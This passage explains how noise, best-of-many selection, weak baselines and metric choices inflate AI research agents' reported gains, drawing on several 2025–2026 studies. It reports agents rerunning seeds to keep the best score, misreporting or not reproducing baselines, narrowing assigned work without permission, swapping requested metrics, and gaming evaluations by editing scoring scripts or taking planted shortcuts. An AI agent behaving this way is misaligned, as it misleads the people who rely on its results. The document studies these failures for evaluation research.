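Keeping the best of 20 results can mislead even when no test data has leaked, because two runs of the same code rarely give the same score. In the learning-rate experiment, the baseline's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, so two runs of the same schedule differ by at least 0.6 points about 40% of the time. An agent that runs each schedule once and gets 90.6% for the new one and 90.0% for the baseline may report an improvement when the difference is only noise.

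Running more seeds exposes this error, but detecting luck with a particular test set would require new images. An agent can make the error even when it reports every run, by reading too much into the best one.

### Where the variation comes from

A new seed makes small differences in the starting weights and image order, and training amplifies them. Using the same seed for both schedules doesn't make the comparison exact, because the weights diverge once the schedules do, and each schedule's result still comes from only one run. Hardware can add a little more variation. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained small models on grid puzzles and found that runs with the same seed did not match exactly across processor types.

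The 0.5 points measure how much accuracy varies on a fixed set of test images. Those images are also a sample, which adds a standard error of about 0.95 points for 1,000 images. Much of this error cancels when both schedules are tested on the same images, but one schedule may happen to suit those images better.

The agent's own choices add variation that the training script's seed doesn't control. An agent given the same task twice may choose a different batch size, image-cropping method or stopping point. Suppose such choices would give a standard deviation of 0.8 points across fresh starts of the project, on top of the 0.5 points from the seed. With one seed per project, the standard deviation of the results is then √(0.5² + 0.8²), or about 0.94 points. Averaging five seeds of one script reduces only the variation from the seed, so the standard deviation falls to 0.83. The standard error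 calculated from those five seeds would be 0.5/√5, or about 0.22, which is fine for a claim about that one script but far too small for a claim about the schedule in general.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured two such components separately in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They studied methods that improve an agent automatically. In these methods, a language model proposes edits to the agent's prompts, saved notes or harness, and the system scores the edited agent on a set of tasks and usually keeps the edits that score higher. Scoring the same edited agent repeatedly gave standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on a fourth, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Rerunning the whole improvement process produced a different agent each time, and the standard deviation of these agents' true quality ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. An error bar based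 only on repeated scoring does not include this variation between runs.

### The smallest difference an experiment can detect

The mean of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. The difference between two such means has a standard error of σ × √(2/*n*). A test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to clear that bar in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

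smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/*n*) = 2.8 × σ × √(2/*n*)

With σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Runs per schedule | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points |
| 44 | 0.3 points |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula assumes that the agent already knows σ. If the agent has to estimate σ from the same five runs per schedule, the detectable difference rises from 0.9 to about 1.0 points, and with one run per schedule it can't estimate σ at all.

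An experiment with too few runs also tends to exaggerate the gains it detects. Suppose the new schedule is really 0.3 points better and the agent runs five seeds of each. The standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, so only a measured gain above 0.62 points counts as significant. That happens about 16% of the time, and the agent then reports a gain more than twice the true one.

Zeng and colleagues applied the same formula to published results. They collected 171 comparisons from nine papers on agent improvement, in which the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. The middle half of the margins ran from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one run of the improvement process.

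To check how reliable such margins are, they ran seven methods repeatedly, for a total of 1,030 independent runs. When a method was run once and scored once, its score typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. By the formula above, a single run per method can reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 16 points. Detecting the median margin of 3.4 points would take about 5 runs per method on the least noisy benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. In simulated rankings on Terminal-Bench, one run per method identified the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

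Some reported gains in this field are much larger, at 10 to 40 points, and a single run can detect gains of that size. Zeng and colleagues traced most of these gains to shortcuts in the evaluation, which is a separate problem from noise.

### How much the best of several runs overstates

Suppose an agent tries *k* schedules, one run each, and all of them are exactly as good as the baseline. Each score is 90.0 plus 0.5 times a random number from a standard bell curve. The highest of the *k* random numbers is below some value *x* only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(*x*)^*k*, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that one of them is below *x*. Differentiating gives the density of the highest value, and its average is

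*m*(*k*) = ∫ *x* · *k* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*

where φ is the density of the bell curve. The best score overstates the true accuracy by σ × *m*(*k*) on average.

| Equal candidates, *k* | *m*(*k*) | Overstatement with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 points |

The best of ten candidates looks about 0.8 points better than it is, which is more than many real improvements. Averaging five seeds per candidate reduces the overstatement by a factor of √5, to about 0.3 points.

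An agent can get this effect from ten seeds of one idea just as well as from ten ideas. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 agent runs from three benchmarks. In the PostTrainBench runs, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules, but in three of their four violations the agent reran one recipe with other seeds and kept the highest score.

### A loop that keeps every apparent gain

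Many research agents work in a loop like this one:

```python
best_score = run(code)
for idea in ideas:
    candidate = apply(idea, code)
    score = run(candidate)
    if score > best_score:
        code, best_score = candidate, score
```

Even if none of 99 ideas has any effect, the loop still records apparent improvements. The chance that the *j*-th run in a random series sets a new record is 1/*j*, so the 99 ideas produce 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 records on average, or about 4.2. The log would typically show accuracy climbing from 90.0% to 91.3% in about four steps, each with a plausible idea behind it, although the true accuracy would be 90.0% throughout.

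The stored score also makes real gains harder to find. Once a lucky run has set the record at 91.0%, an idea that truly adds 0.3 points also needs a lucky run to beat it.

An agent can avoid that second problem by rerunning the current version alongside every new idea, but then it accepts more false gains. Suppose one idea in ten adds 0.3 points and the rest do nothing. With a single run of each version, a useful idea looks better 66% of the time and a useless one 50%. Out of 100 ideas, about 7 useful and 45 useless ones would look better, so only 13% of the apparent improvements would be real.

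Zeng and colleagues ran two of the improvement methods eight times each on Terminal-Bench, then rescored every intermediate version with eight attempts per task instead of one. The agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end according to the loops' own scores, but the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points on rescoring.

Some of the proposed edits were useful. In a separate test, the team generated 100 sets of instructions for the agent and scored each 160 times. The best reached a success rate of 57.5%, against an average of 49.2%. The loop's problem was identifying the good ones. When the team compared pairs from a second pool of 100 using a single score for each, the better one won 49.7% of the time. Edits that made the agent worse were 30.5% of that pool but 62.1% of those accepted over the baseline. The 62.1% figure is uncertain by about 43 points either way, so it doesn't show that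 selection did worse than chance. These tests covered only Terminal-Bench, where scores are noisiest.

Rerunning the winning version with fresh seeds gives its true accuracy on average, because the luck in the new runs is independent of the luck that made the agent choose it. Metoyer's experiment included this check, although the search was a conventional algorithm without a language model. Two search methods each tried 120 reward functions for the grid puzzles, with three seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then tested the three best from each method on ten fresh seeds per task, scoring them from 0 to 1.

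CMA-ES is a method that concentrates its search around the candidates that have scored well so far. Its three finalists all scored lower in the check, by 0.120, 0.096 and 0.179, while the three from random search scored higher, by 0.022, 0.042 and 0.108. The best CMA-ES score had been well ahead before the check (0.707 against 0.610), but afterwards random search led, 0.632 to 0.596. The falls fit the best-of-*k* calculation, but the rises don't, since Metoyer also picked the random-search finalists for their high scores. Candidates within a batch shared their seeds, so those finalists may have come from batches with unlucky seeds.

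### What agents do with apparent improvements

Shi and colleagues checked whether research agents interpreted their own results correctly, using two benchmarks that log each experiment's real result. In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to beat the speed record for training a small language model. In Chip-Bench, they improve a hardware design that a hidden grader scores. A language model extracted the agent's verdict on each experiment from the agent's notes, and the team compared it with the logged result. The table covers 310 speedrun experiments and 150 from Chip-Bench.

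| What happened to the experiment | Agent saw an improvement | Agent saw no improvement | Agent gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun: it beat the run's best so far | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| Speedrun: a later experiment built on it | 91% | 20% | 33% |
| Chip-Bench: it beat the run's best so far | 29% | 20% | 31% |
| Chip-Bench: a later experiment built on it | 52% | 60% | 51% |

Results that the speedrun agents called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than results they dismissed. But the agents claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since rerunning the same configuration changes the loss by more than most of the agents' modifications do. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a gain that wasn't real.

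On Chip-Bench, experiments that the agent called improvements beat the run's best design so far about as often as experiments the agent said nothing about. Noise is a less obvious explanation here, because the grader was hidden and the agents may have been measuring something different from what it scored.

The 16% could underestimate or overestimate real improvements. An experiment can improve on the version it started from and still fall short of the run's best, and the agent may have meant only that it improved on the starting version. But if a rerun moves the loss that much, some of the 16% were probably lucky too. Only six speedrun runs logged these results, so a few agents could strongly influence the percentages.

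### Validation scores and test scores on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. An agent produces many candidate solutions, picks one by its validation score, and gets a test score for that one only. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the share of attempts that earned a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had picked the candidate with the best test score instead. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

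No agent could legitimately choose by test score, so the 9 to 13 points measure how much the agents lost by choosing on validation scores. One explanation is that, over many rounds, the candidates overfit the validation examples. Another is noise in the validation scores. In the earlier systems, each candidate made its own data split and reported its own score, so a worse candidate could be chosen because of a lucky split.

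*AIRA2* tests these explanations by changing how the system scores candidates. Before the search begins, the system sets aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and 10% for the final choice. It hides the labels from the agents and scores every candidate itself. The agents' average position on the competition leaderboards kept rising between 24 and 72 hours with this fixed evaluation, but stopped improving with self-reported scores. The paper reports a benefit of 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the averages in its results table imply slightly more (15.0 and 19.7). The system's choice was still about 4 points below the best available candidate.

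They conclude that noise caused most of the earlier decline. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, final candidates chosen on that data should have done clearly worse on the test set than those chosen on the untouched 10%, but the difference was marginal. "Noise" is a broad label here, because the new evaluation also stops agents from gaming their own scores and removes bugs in scoring code the agents wrote themselves, one of which had produced perfect validation scores.

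*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports the same kind of gap, especially for agents whose attempts share little information. It suggests that the gap grows with the number of different validation procedures the attempts use, which would fit this explanation, but it doesn't test the idea.

Real overfitting also occurs, particularly when the validation set is tiny. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent developed the method using results from six models, while the researchers kept a seventh hidden. Over 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on the six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One hidden model is a small test, but an error of 0.01 on the other six is hard to explain except by overfitting.

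### Misread significance tests

An agent can run a statistical test and still misread the result. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if there were no real effect. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the effect is 96% likely to be real, and one of 0.40 from three seeds does not show that two schedules are equally good. Running many tests also makes it more likely that a small p-value will appear by chance. If an agent runs independent tests of 20 useless ideas at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

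Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that tests hypotheses on existing datasets, mostly in biology and the social sciences. One agent designs a series of tests and another runs them. When they sorted POPPER's failures by cause, misread p-values came first:

| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
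|---|---|
| Misinterpreted p-value | 35.9% |
| Ineffective test design | 28.1% |
| Test did not follow from the hypothesis | 17.2% |
| Test coded incorrectly | 8.6% |
| Hallucination | 0.8% |

A language model did the sorting, and people then inspected it. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the shares may differ for current models. The shares suggest that writing correct code was a smaller problem than knowing what to test and how to interpret the results.

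Huang and colleagues also shuffled the columns of each dataset to destroy any real relationship, then measured how often agents still claimed an effect. The intended error rate was 10%. On a benchmark spanning six fields, an agent based on OpenAI's o1 that only wrote and ran analysis code claimed an effect in 24.8% of the shuffled cases, while POPPER did so in 10.3%. On two sets of gene hypotheses, the simpler agent's error rate stayed well below 10%, but it missed most of the real effects.

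POPPER limits false findings by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It multiplies the e-values as the tests come in and accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 10. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, no matter when the agent decides to stop. In one example, the first test of a hypothesis about a gene had a p-value of 1.0, which made the product 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which would pass as significant on its own, but the product rose only to 2.67. A later test with a p-value of 0.00047 raised it to 30.8. The guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid and each test follows from the hypothesis. Removing the step that checks relevance raised the rate of false findings on the gene tasks to between 30% and 34%.

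### When single runs are a reasonable screen

In early experiments with a limited budget, it can be better to try many ideas once and discard the weak ones than to measure a few precisely. Whether this works depends on how much the ideas differ in performance compared with the noise.

Suppose an agent can do 50 runs. It can test 50 schedules once each or 10 schedules five times each, then pick the one with the highest average. For the table, suppose the schedules' true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with σ = 0.5 as before.

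| Standard deviation of true effects | 50 schedules, one run each: true gain of the winner | Apparent gain | 10 schedules, five runs each: true gain of the winner | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

When the true effects vary by 1 point, single runs find a better schedule than the other plan does. When they vary by 0.1 points, neither plan finds much improvement, but single runs do slightly worse, and the impressive score they produce is almost entirely due to luck. The two plans perform equally well when the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, or 0.7σ.

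Evidence from agents fits this pattern. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long engineering tasks, picking the best of eight attempts by development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half the gain a perfect choice would have given. Separate attempts at a long task probably differ far more than the small edits that Zeng and colleagues studied, where one score was no better than a coin toss. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares search strategies on 18 machine-learning research tasks, found that a simple loop that builds on its best result so far nearly matched the best of the more elaborate strategies. Such loops tended to do better when there were many ways to improve. Noise also matters less when the agent is improving a program with a deterministic score, because a rerun gives the same number.

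Even a good screen only identifies which ideas deserve more runs. In the first row of the table, the single-run winner is a real improvement, but its score overstates the gain by half a point. To report the gain, the agent has to rerun the winner and the baseline with fresh seeds and leave the screening score out of the average. Ten seeds of each would add 20 runs to the original 50 and could reliably detect a difference of 0.6 points.

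## Weak, untuned and misconfigured baselines

Rerunning both schedules with fresh seeds removes luck from the comparison, but the new schedule can still win because the baseline performs worse than it should. A fair baseline is a strong current method, correctly implemented, with the same data, computing time and tuning effort as the new method. Tuning means trying different settings, such as the batch size or the highest learning rate, and keeping those that score best on the validation set.

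### Four baseline faults

| Fault | Example | A check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or trivial baseline | The agent compares the new schedule with a constant learning rate, although most researchers lower the rate during training | Look up what recent papers on the task use |
| Untuned baseline | The agent tries 20 settings for the new schedule and one for the old | Count the runs of each method in the logs |
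| Broken baseline | A wrong setting ends the old schedule's training halfway | Compare the baseline's accuracy with its published accuracy |
| Copied or misreported score | The agent takes the old schedule's accuracy from a paper that used smaller images | Trace the score to its source and compare the conditions |

A broken baseline often contains a silent bug, which creates a false gain for the new method. The same bug in the new method would usually hide a real gain. Copying a published baseline score is fine if the data, training time and measure of success all match those of the new experiment.

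A simple baseline can be a strong one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and recombines programs, with two simple alternatives. The comparison covered nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method and problem. The first alternative samples many separate programs from the model and keeps the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also shows the model some of its earlier programs, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. However, ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem.

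Prompts also need to match across methods. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best published result in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Three runs are too few to measure the effect, but giving the hints to only one of two methods would make the comparison unfair.

### One default run against the best of twenty

Suppose the old schedule and a new one both average 90.0%, whatever their settings. An agent runs the old schedule once with default settings, and the new one once with each of 20 settings. By the best-of-*k* calculation, the best of the 20 runs averages 1.87 standard deviations above 90.0%, so the new schedule appears about 0.9 points better by chance alone.

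Now suppose the settings do matter. For both schedules, the true accuracy of different settings varies around 90.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the old schedule's default is a typical setting. A single score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 points, and the best of 20 beats the default by about 1.3 points on average. Half of that gain is luck and half is a real benefit of the chosen setting, but the old schedule would have improved just as much with the same search.

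Rerunning both schedules with ten fresh seeds removes only the half of the new schedule's lead that came from luck. The new schedule would still lead by about 0.7 points, roughly three standard errors, so the agent could report a statistically significant improvement even though neither schedule is better. If the agent also tries 20 settings of the old schedule, the expected difference falls to zero.

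Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal tuning, however, because a method with six settings needs a longer search than one with two. The baseline's developers may also have already tuned its default values, in which case further search improves the baseline less than in this example.

### Why agents neglect the baseline

An agent that has found a promising idea tends to keep working on it, and all of this effort goes to the new method. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve on the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks. When an agent found a helpful component in the first hour, it often spent the rest of a 12-hour run tuning seeds and learning rates around it.

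Reproducing a baseline usually doesn't improve the agent's result, because the task rewards only the new method's score. Zhong and colleagues even gave their agents extra instructions not to use computing time to tune the baseline or run it with several seeds. This made sense in their setup because people had already reproduced each baseline and checked it against the published result. That took substantial work, including adding a training pipeline for three benchmarks whose original release lacked one. An agent working alone would have to reproduce and check the baseline itself.

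A failed reproduction of the baseline can also look like a success for the new method. Suppose one in five implementations contains a bug that lowers the score by 3 points. The agent investigates when the new method scores badly, but accepts a low baseline score because it produces the improvement the agent was hoping for. If the agent fixes every such bug in the new method and none in the baseline, an equally good new method will appear 0.6 points better on average. That average comes from the one project in five where the new method appears 3 points better, so an unexpectedly large gain is a good reason to check the baseline.

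Some agents tune too little in general. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), telling AIDE, an agent that builds machine-learning models, to tune its settings improved its scores on most of nine competitions. Such an agent may treat the baseline and the new method alike, but the comparison then depends on which method has better defaults.

### A 27-point gain over a weak starting model

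In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent redesigned an image classifier over about ten weeks. The classifier was a transformer, a type of network built from attention layers. In image classifiers, these layers usually combine information from different regions of the image, but here they compared feature channels. The agent tested one change at a time and kept it if accuracy improved.

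On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, a gain of 26.92 points. The first change the agent kept, adding a feedforward layer to every block of the network, accounted for 21.41 of those points, or about 80%. This layer, which processes the output of attention, is a standard part of transformers, so the starting model lacked something most competing models would have had. Dozens of later experiments added the other 5.5 points.

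The 21 points reflect the weakness of the starting model more than the value of the layer. When the agent later removed the feedforward layer from a much improved model, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points. The final model was also more than three times as large as the starting one, with 5.81 million adjustable weights against 1.72 million. A fair test of the design would compare it with an existing classifier of about the same size, trained in the same way.

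The agent made much less progress when it started from a strong model. On ImageNet, a larger and harder dataset, it began with its own best earlier design and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% in 18 experiments. The improved model had about 20% more weights.

Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the original model is a weak baseline, and they were studying the agent's behaviour rather than promoting its design. It would be an error for an agent's paper to present the 27 points as an advantage over existing methods. This was also one run on one problem, so another agent's gains might be distributed differently.

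### Strong baselines that the agent can't choose

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) supplied the baselines instead of letting the agent choose them. Its tasks came from five papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. Each task removed the paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the existing baselines. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

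The agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs, on a task about explaining a model's predictions for time series. Garikaparthi and colleagues report a gain of 11.5%, the average of a 31% gain on one measure and an 8% loss on the other. The agent scored 0.589 on the first measure, also beating the 0.463 scored by the method the researchers had withheld.

How good a run looks depends strongly on what it is compared with. On a task that requires a model to learn new classes of images without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy. That is 91% of the withheld method's score (88.0%) but lower than the supplied baseline's (86.75%), so the agent would have done better by submitting the baseline unchanged.

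Judging by the logs, agents often didn't use the baseline to check their progress. They committed to a method without reproducing the baseline first, or changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell whether they were improving. In one reinforcement-learning run, the agent described its pipeline as in a "strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

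One success in 15 is a poor estimate for current agents. Zhong and colleagues used newer models and gave each run eight powerful GPUs, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the best published result on 18 of 20 benchmarks. Their tasks also allowed changes that would make a comparison of methods unfair. On a forecasting benchmark, the agent combined 14 models that took about 49 GPU-hours to train, compared with 4.5 for the baseline. The error fell by 14.7%, but the baseline never had the same computing time.

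A correctly reproduced baseline can also be a poor choice of method. In a task that involved finding cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus replaced the benchmark's object detector, RetinaNet, with another well-known detector, Faster R-CNN, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. This is useful engineering, but much of the gain came from replacing a published baseline that was poorly suited to the task.

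### Misreported and unreproduced baselines

Of the 15 submissions in *Into the Unknown* that misreported baseline results, 12 came from the three agents built on open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), which produced a third of all submissions. The other three came from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Many more submissions failed to reproduce a baseline as required. Lee and colleagues recorded this failure in 69 of the 120 submissions by agents other than Claude Opus 4.8. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in the study, failed in 5 of its 15 submissions. The agents had the original papers' code and data and no time limit, so missing materials or a deadline can't easily explain most of these failures.

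A comparison has little value if the baseline couldn't be reproduced, even when the paper accurately reports that failure. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 21 of them the agent had narrowed the required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or switching to an easier comparison.

The conditions of a comparison can even change which method wins. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline when both methods were fitted to 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, but lost when both were fitted to the full dataset. The agent reported the method's limitations in its paper, but the first comparison alone would have made the method look like a clear improvement.

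### How much of the gain survives a better baseline

The most direct way to audit an agent's paper would be to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method and measure how much of the gain remains. No published study seems to have done this for a collection of agent-written papers, but several have made similar comparisons.

On six of their benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that could only tune the baseline's existing settings, not change its structure or loss. The agent had the same model, GPUs and 12-hour limit as before, and a standard search algorithm picked the values. The table compares this agent's gains with the average of four unrestricted runs.

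| Benchmark | Baseline already tuned in its source paper? | Gain from tuning alone | Gain with any change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (genomics) | No | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 4.6% | 47.9% |

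Tuning alone recovered almost half of the gain on the first two benchmarks and about a tenth on the last three. The gains on ATAT are too small to interpret. Tuning produced gains of about the same size in both groups, and the shares differ because the unrestricted agent found much more effective structural changes on the last three benchmarks. The shares are therefore not evidence that tuning matters most when the original researchers hadn't done it. Each tuning figure also appears to come from a single run.

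Ordinary hyperparameter tuning looks like a strong baseline for autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which a language model repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to improve its score. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested nine search methods on this task for 24 hours each, with three seeds. The best standard tuning algorithms outperformed an agent that could edit the code freely, and reached about the same performance as the agent roughly four times faster. The agents used fairly small models, so a frontier model might do better.

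*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) adapted autoresearch to prediction from tables. With 50 trials each, standard tuning matched or beat the agent on three of four datasets, though the agent ran only once per dataset because of the cost. In both studies, comparing the agent only with the untuned starting program would not have shown that ordinary tuning could match most or all of the agent's gain.

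A baseline can also lose because its prompt lacks one instruction. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains from methods that automatically improve an agent's prompts and notes. From the improved instructions, they picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for the gain and added it to the original agent as a single sentence. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, adding this sentence recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. The sentence typically specified the answer format that the scoring program accepted, or adapted the agent to a version of the benchmark that differed from the official one.

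That audit covered unusually large gains, so the 90% doesn't apply to a typical improvement of a few points. Zeng and colleagues also knew which sentence to add because they had seen the improved instructions. Someone setting up the baseline beforehand might not have thought of it. But once an agent has found such a rule, it can add the rule to the baseline and rerun the comparison with little extra work.

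## Metric shortcuts and convenient benchmarks

Even a comparison with a strong, well-tuned baseline can mislead if the score measures the wrong thing, or if the agent raised the score without doing the task. This can happen in four ways.

*An unsuitable metric* is calculated correctly but doesn't answer the question. Suppose 950 of 1,000 medical scans are healthy and 50 show a tumour. A program that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate but finds no tumours. A second program that finds 40 of the tumours and raises 60 false alarms is far more useful, but it is only 93% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and tumour scans, ranks the second program higher, at 87% compared with 50% for the first.

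A *swapped metric* is one the agent uses in place of the metric the person asked for. The replacement may be reasonable, but the person can't compare it with earlier results. For example, a model with a balanced accuracy of 87% could be better or worse than one with a published accuracy of 94%.

A *flattering benchmark* is one the agent chose because it makes the agent's method look good. The same dataset would be a fair choice if the agent had picked it because most papers on the topic use it.

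*Specification gaming* raises the score without the intended work, as when an agent edits the scoring script to skip difficult images.

A reader can often spot an unsuitable metric in the paper, and a swapped one by comparing the paper with the task. A flattering benchmark is harder to identify because the paper rarely includes the agent's reason for choosing it. Evidence of gaming is usually in the code and logs. The problems can overlap. For example, an agent asked for balanced accuracy that reports 95% accuracy on the scans has swapped the metric for an unsuitable one.

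### Which benchmarks agents choose

Luo and colleagues studied why an agent chooses particular datasets by varying the information they gave it. They built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty for their symbol-pattern task and gave each a random five-letter name. The prompt listed the datasets in random order and told the agent to pick four. One version also included a previous best score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

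Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four datasets on the list. When the prompt included the scores, it chose from the supplied datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those runs it took the first four. Without the scores, the share was 79.6%. Choosing four datasets at random would produce the first four about once in 4,845 runs. The list was in random order, so this favoured neither easy nor hard datasets.

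Including the scores in the prompt strongly affected the AI Scientist-v2's output. Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 research ideas with each version of the prompt, but only 350 of the ideas generated with the scores and 308 of those generated without them named a benchmark.

| Share of choices by difficulty | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with scores | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |
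| Prompt without scores | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |

When the system saw no scores, its choices were spread evenly across the datasets, as expected, since the random names gave no hint of difficulty. When it saw scores, it clearly preferred datasets on which earlier methods had done well. It may have been looking for easy success, though this would be an odd strategy for an agent trying to beat the record, because a high previous score leaves less room for improvement. It may instead have treated a high score as a sign of a good benchmark.

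Neither system had run an experiment when it made its choice, so it could not have based that choice on its own results. The experiment therefore doesn't test the more damaging behaviour, in which an agent tries many benchmarks and keeps those where its method wins.

### Which metrics they report

The two equally valid measures in the metric experiment were both weighted versions of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row of symbols a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

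shape-weighted accuracy = total weight of correctly classified rows / total weight of all rows

Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Luo and colleagues made the two metrics diverge by flipping 30% of the test labels on rows with all four shapes, or on rows with all four colours. When the flipped labels were on the four-shape rows, a simple classifier scored 68.0% on shape-weighted accuracy and 71.5% on colour-weighted accuracy. When they were on the four-colour rows, it scored 66.6% and 61.6% respectively.

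Each system ran ten times under each combination of noise and list order.

| Listed first | Measure lowered by the noise | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | Shape only: 10 | Shape only: 2; both: 5; neither: 3 |
| Shape | Colour | Shape only: 10 | Both: 4; neither: 6 |
| Colour | Shape | Both: 10 | Both: 6; neither: 4 |
| Colour | Colour | Shape only: 3; both: 7 | Both: 7; neither: 3 |

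Luo and colleagues interpret these choices as arbitrary, not as attempts to look good. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not the noise had lowered it. According to the logs, it made this choice while planning, before it had any results. Of the 25 runs across both systems that reported exactly one of the two measures, 13 reported the one that the noise favoured and 12 reported the other.

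One row does fit opportunism. When the colour measure was listed first, three of ten Agent Laboratory runs dropped it if noise had lowered its score, and none of ten dropped it otherwise. But a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither of the requested measures in 16 of its 40 runs, and instead used alternatives such as the F1 score, the training loss or a measure of its own. Training loss is a particularly poor replacement because it doesn't show how the classifier performs on new data. The comparison of the two weighted measures can't rule out that the system sometimes chose a replacement because it gave a better-looking result, and even an arbitrary swap leaves the user without the result they asked for.

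### Where error ends and gaming begins

Researchers define specification gaming differently. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a language model for agents, excludes ordinary errors and unfinished work unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation. Its developers confirm a case only when they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and leave cases with missing evidence for a person to review.

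METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the word "cheating" for exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad et al., 2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that broke no stated rule but inflated the public test score. Frontier agents took these shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and instructions not to take them barely helped. Some of these runs might not count as cheating under METR's definition, even though their scores were just as misleading as scores obtained by cheating.

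An agent can meet any of these definitions without planning to deceive. Occamy-1.0's developers attributed the gaming they saw mainly to defects in the tasks and evaluation software rather than to strategic deception. They limit this conclusion to models with about 35 billion parameters, the size of theirs.

### Gaming rates in two harnesses

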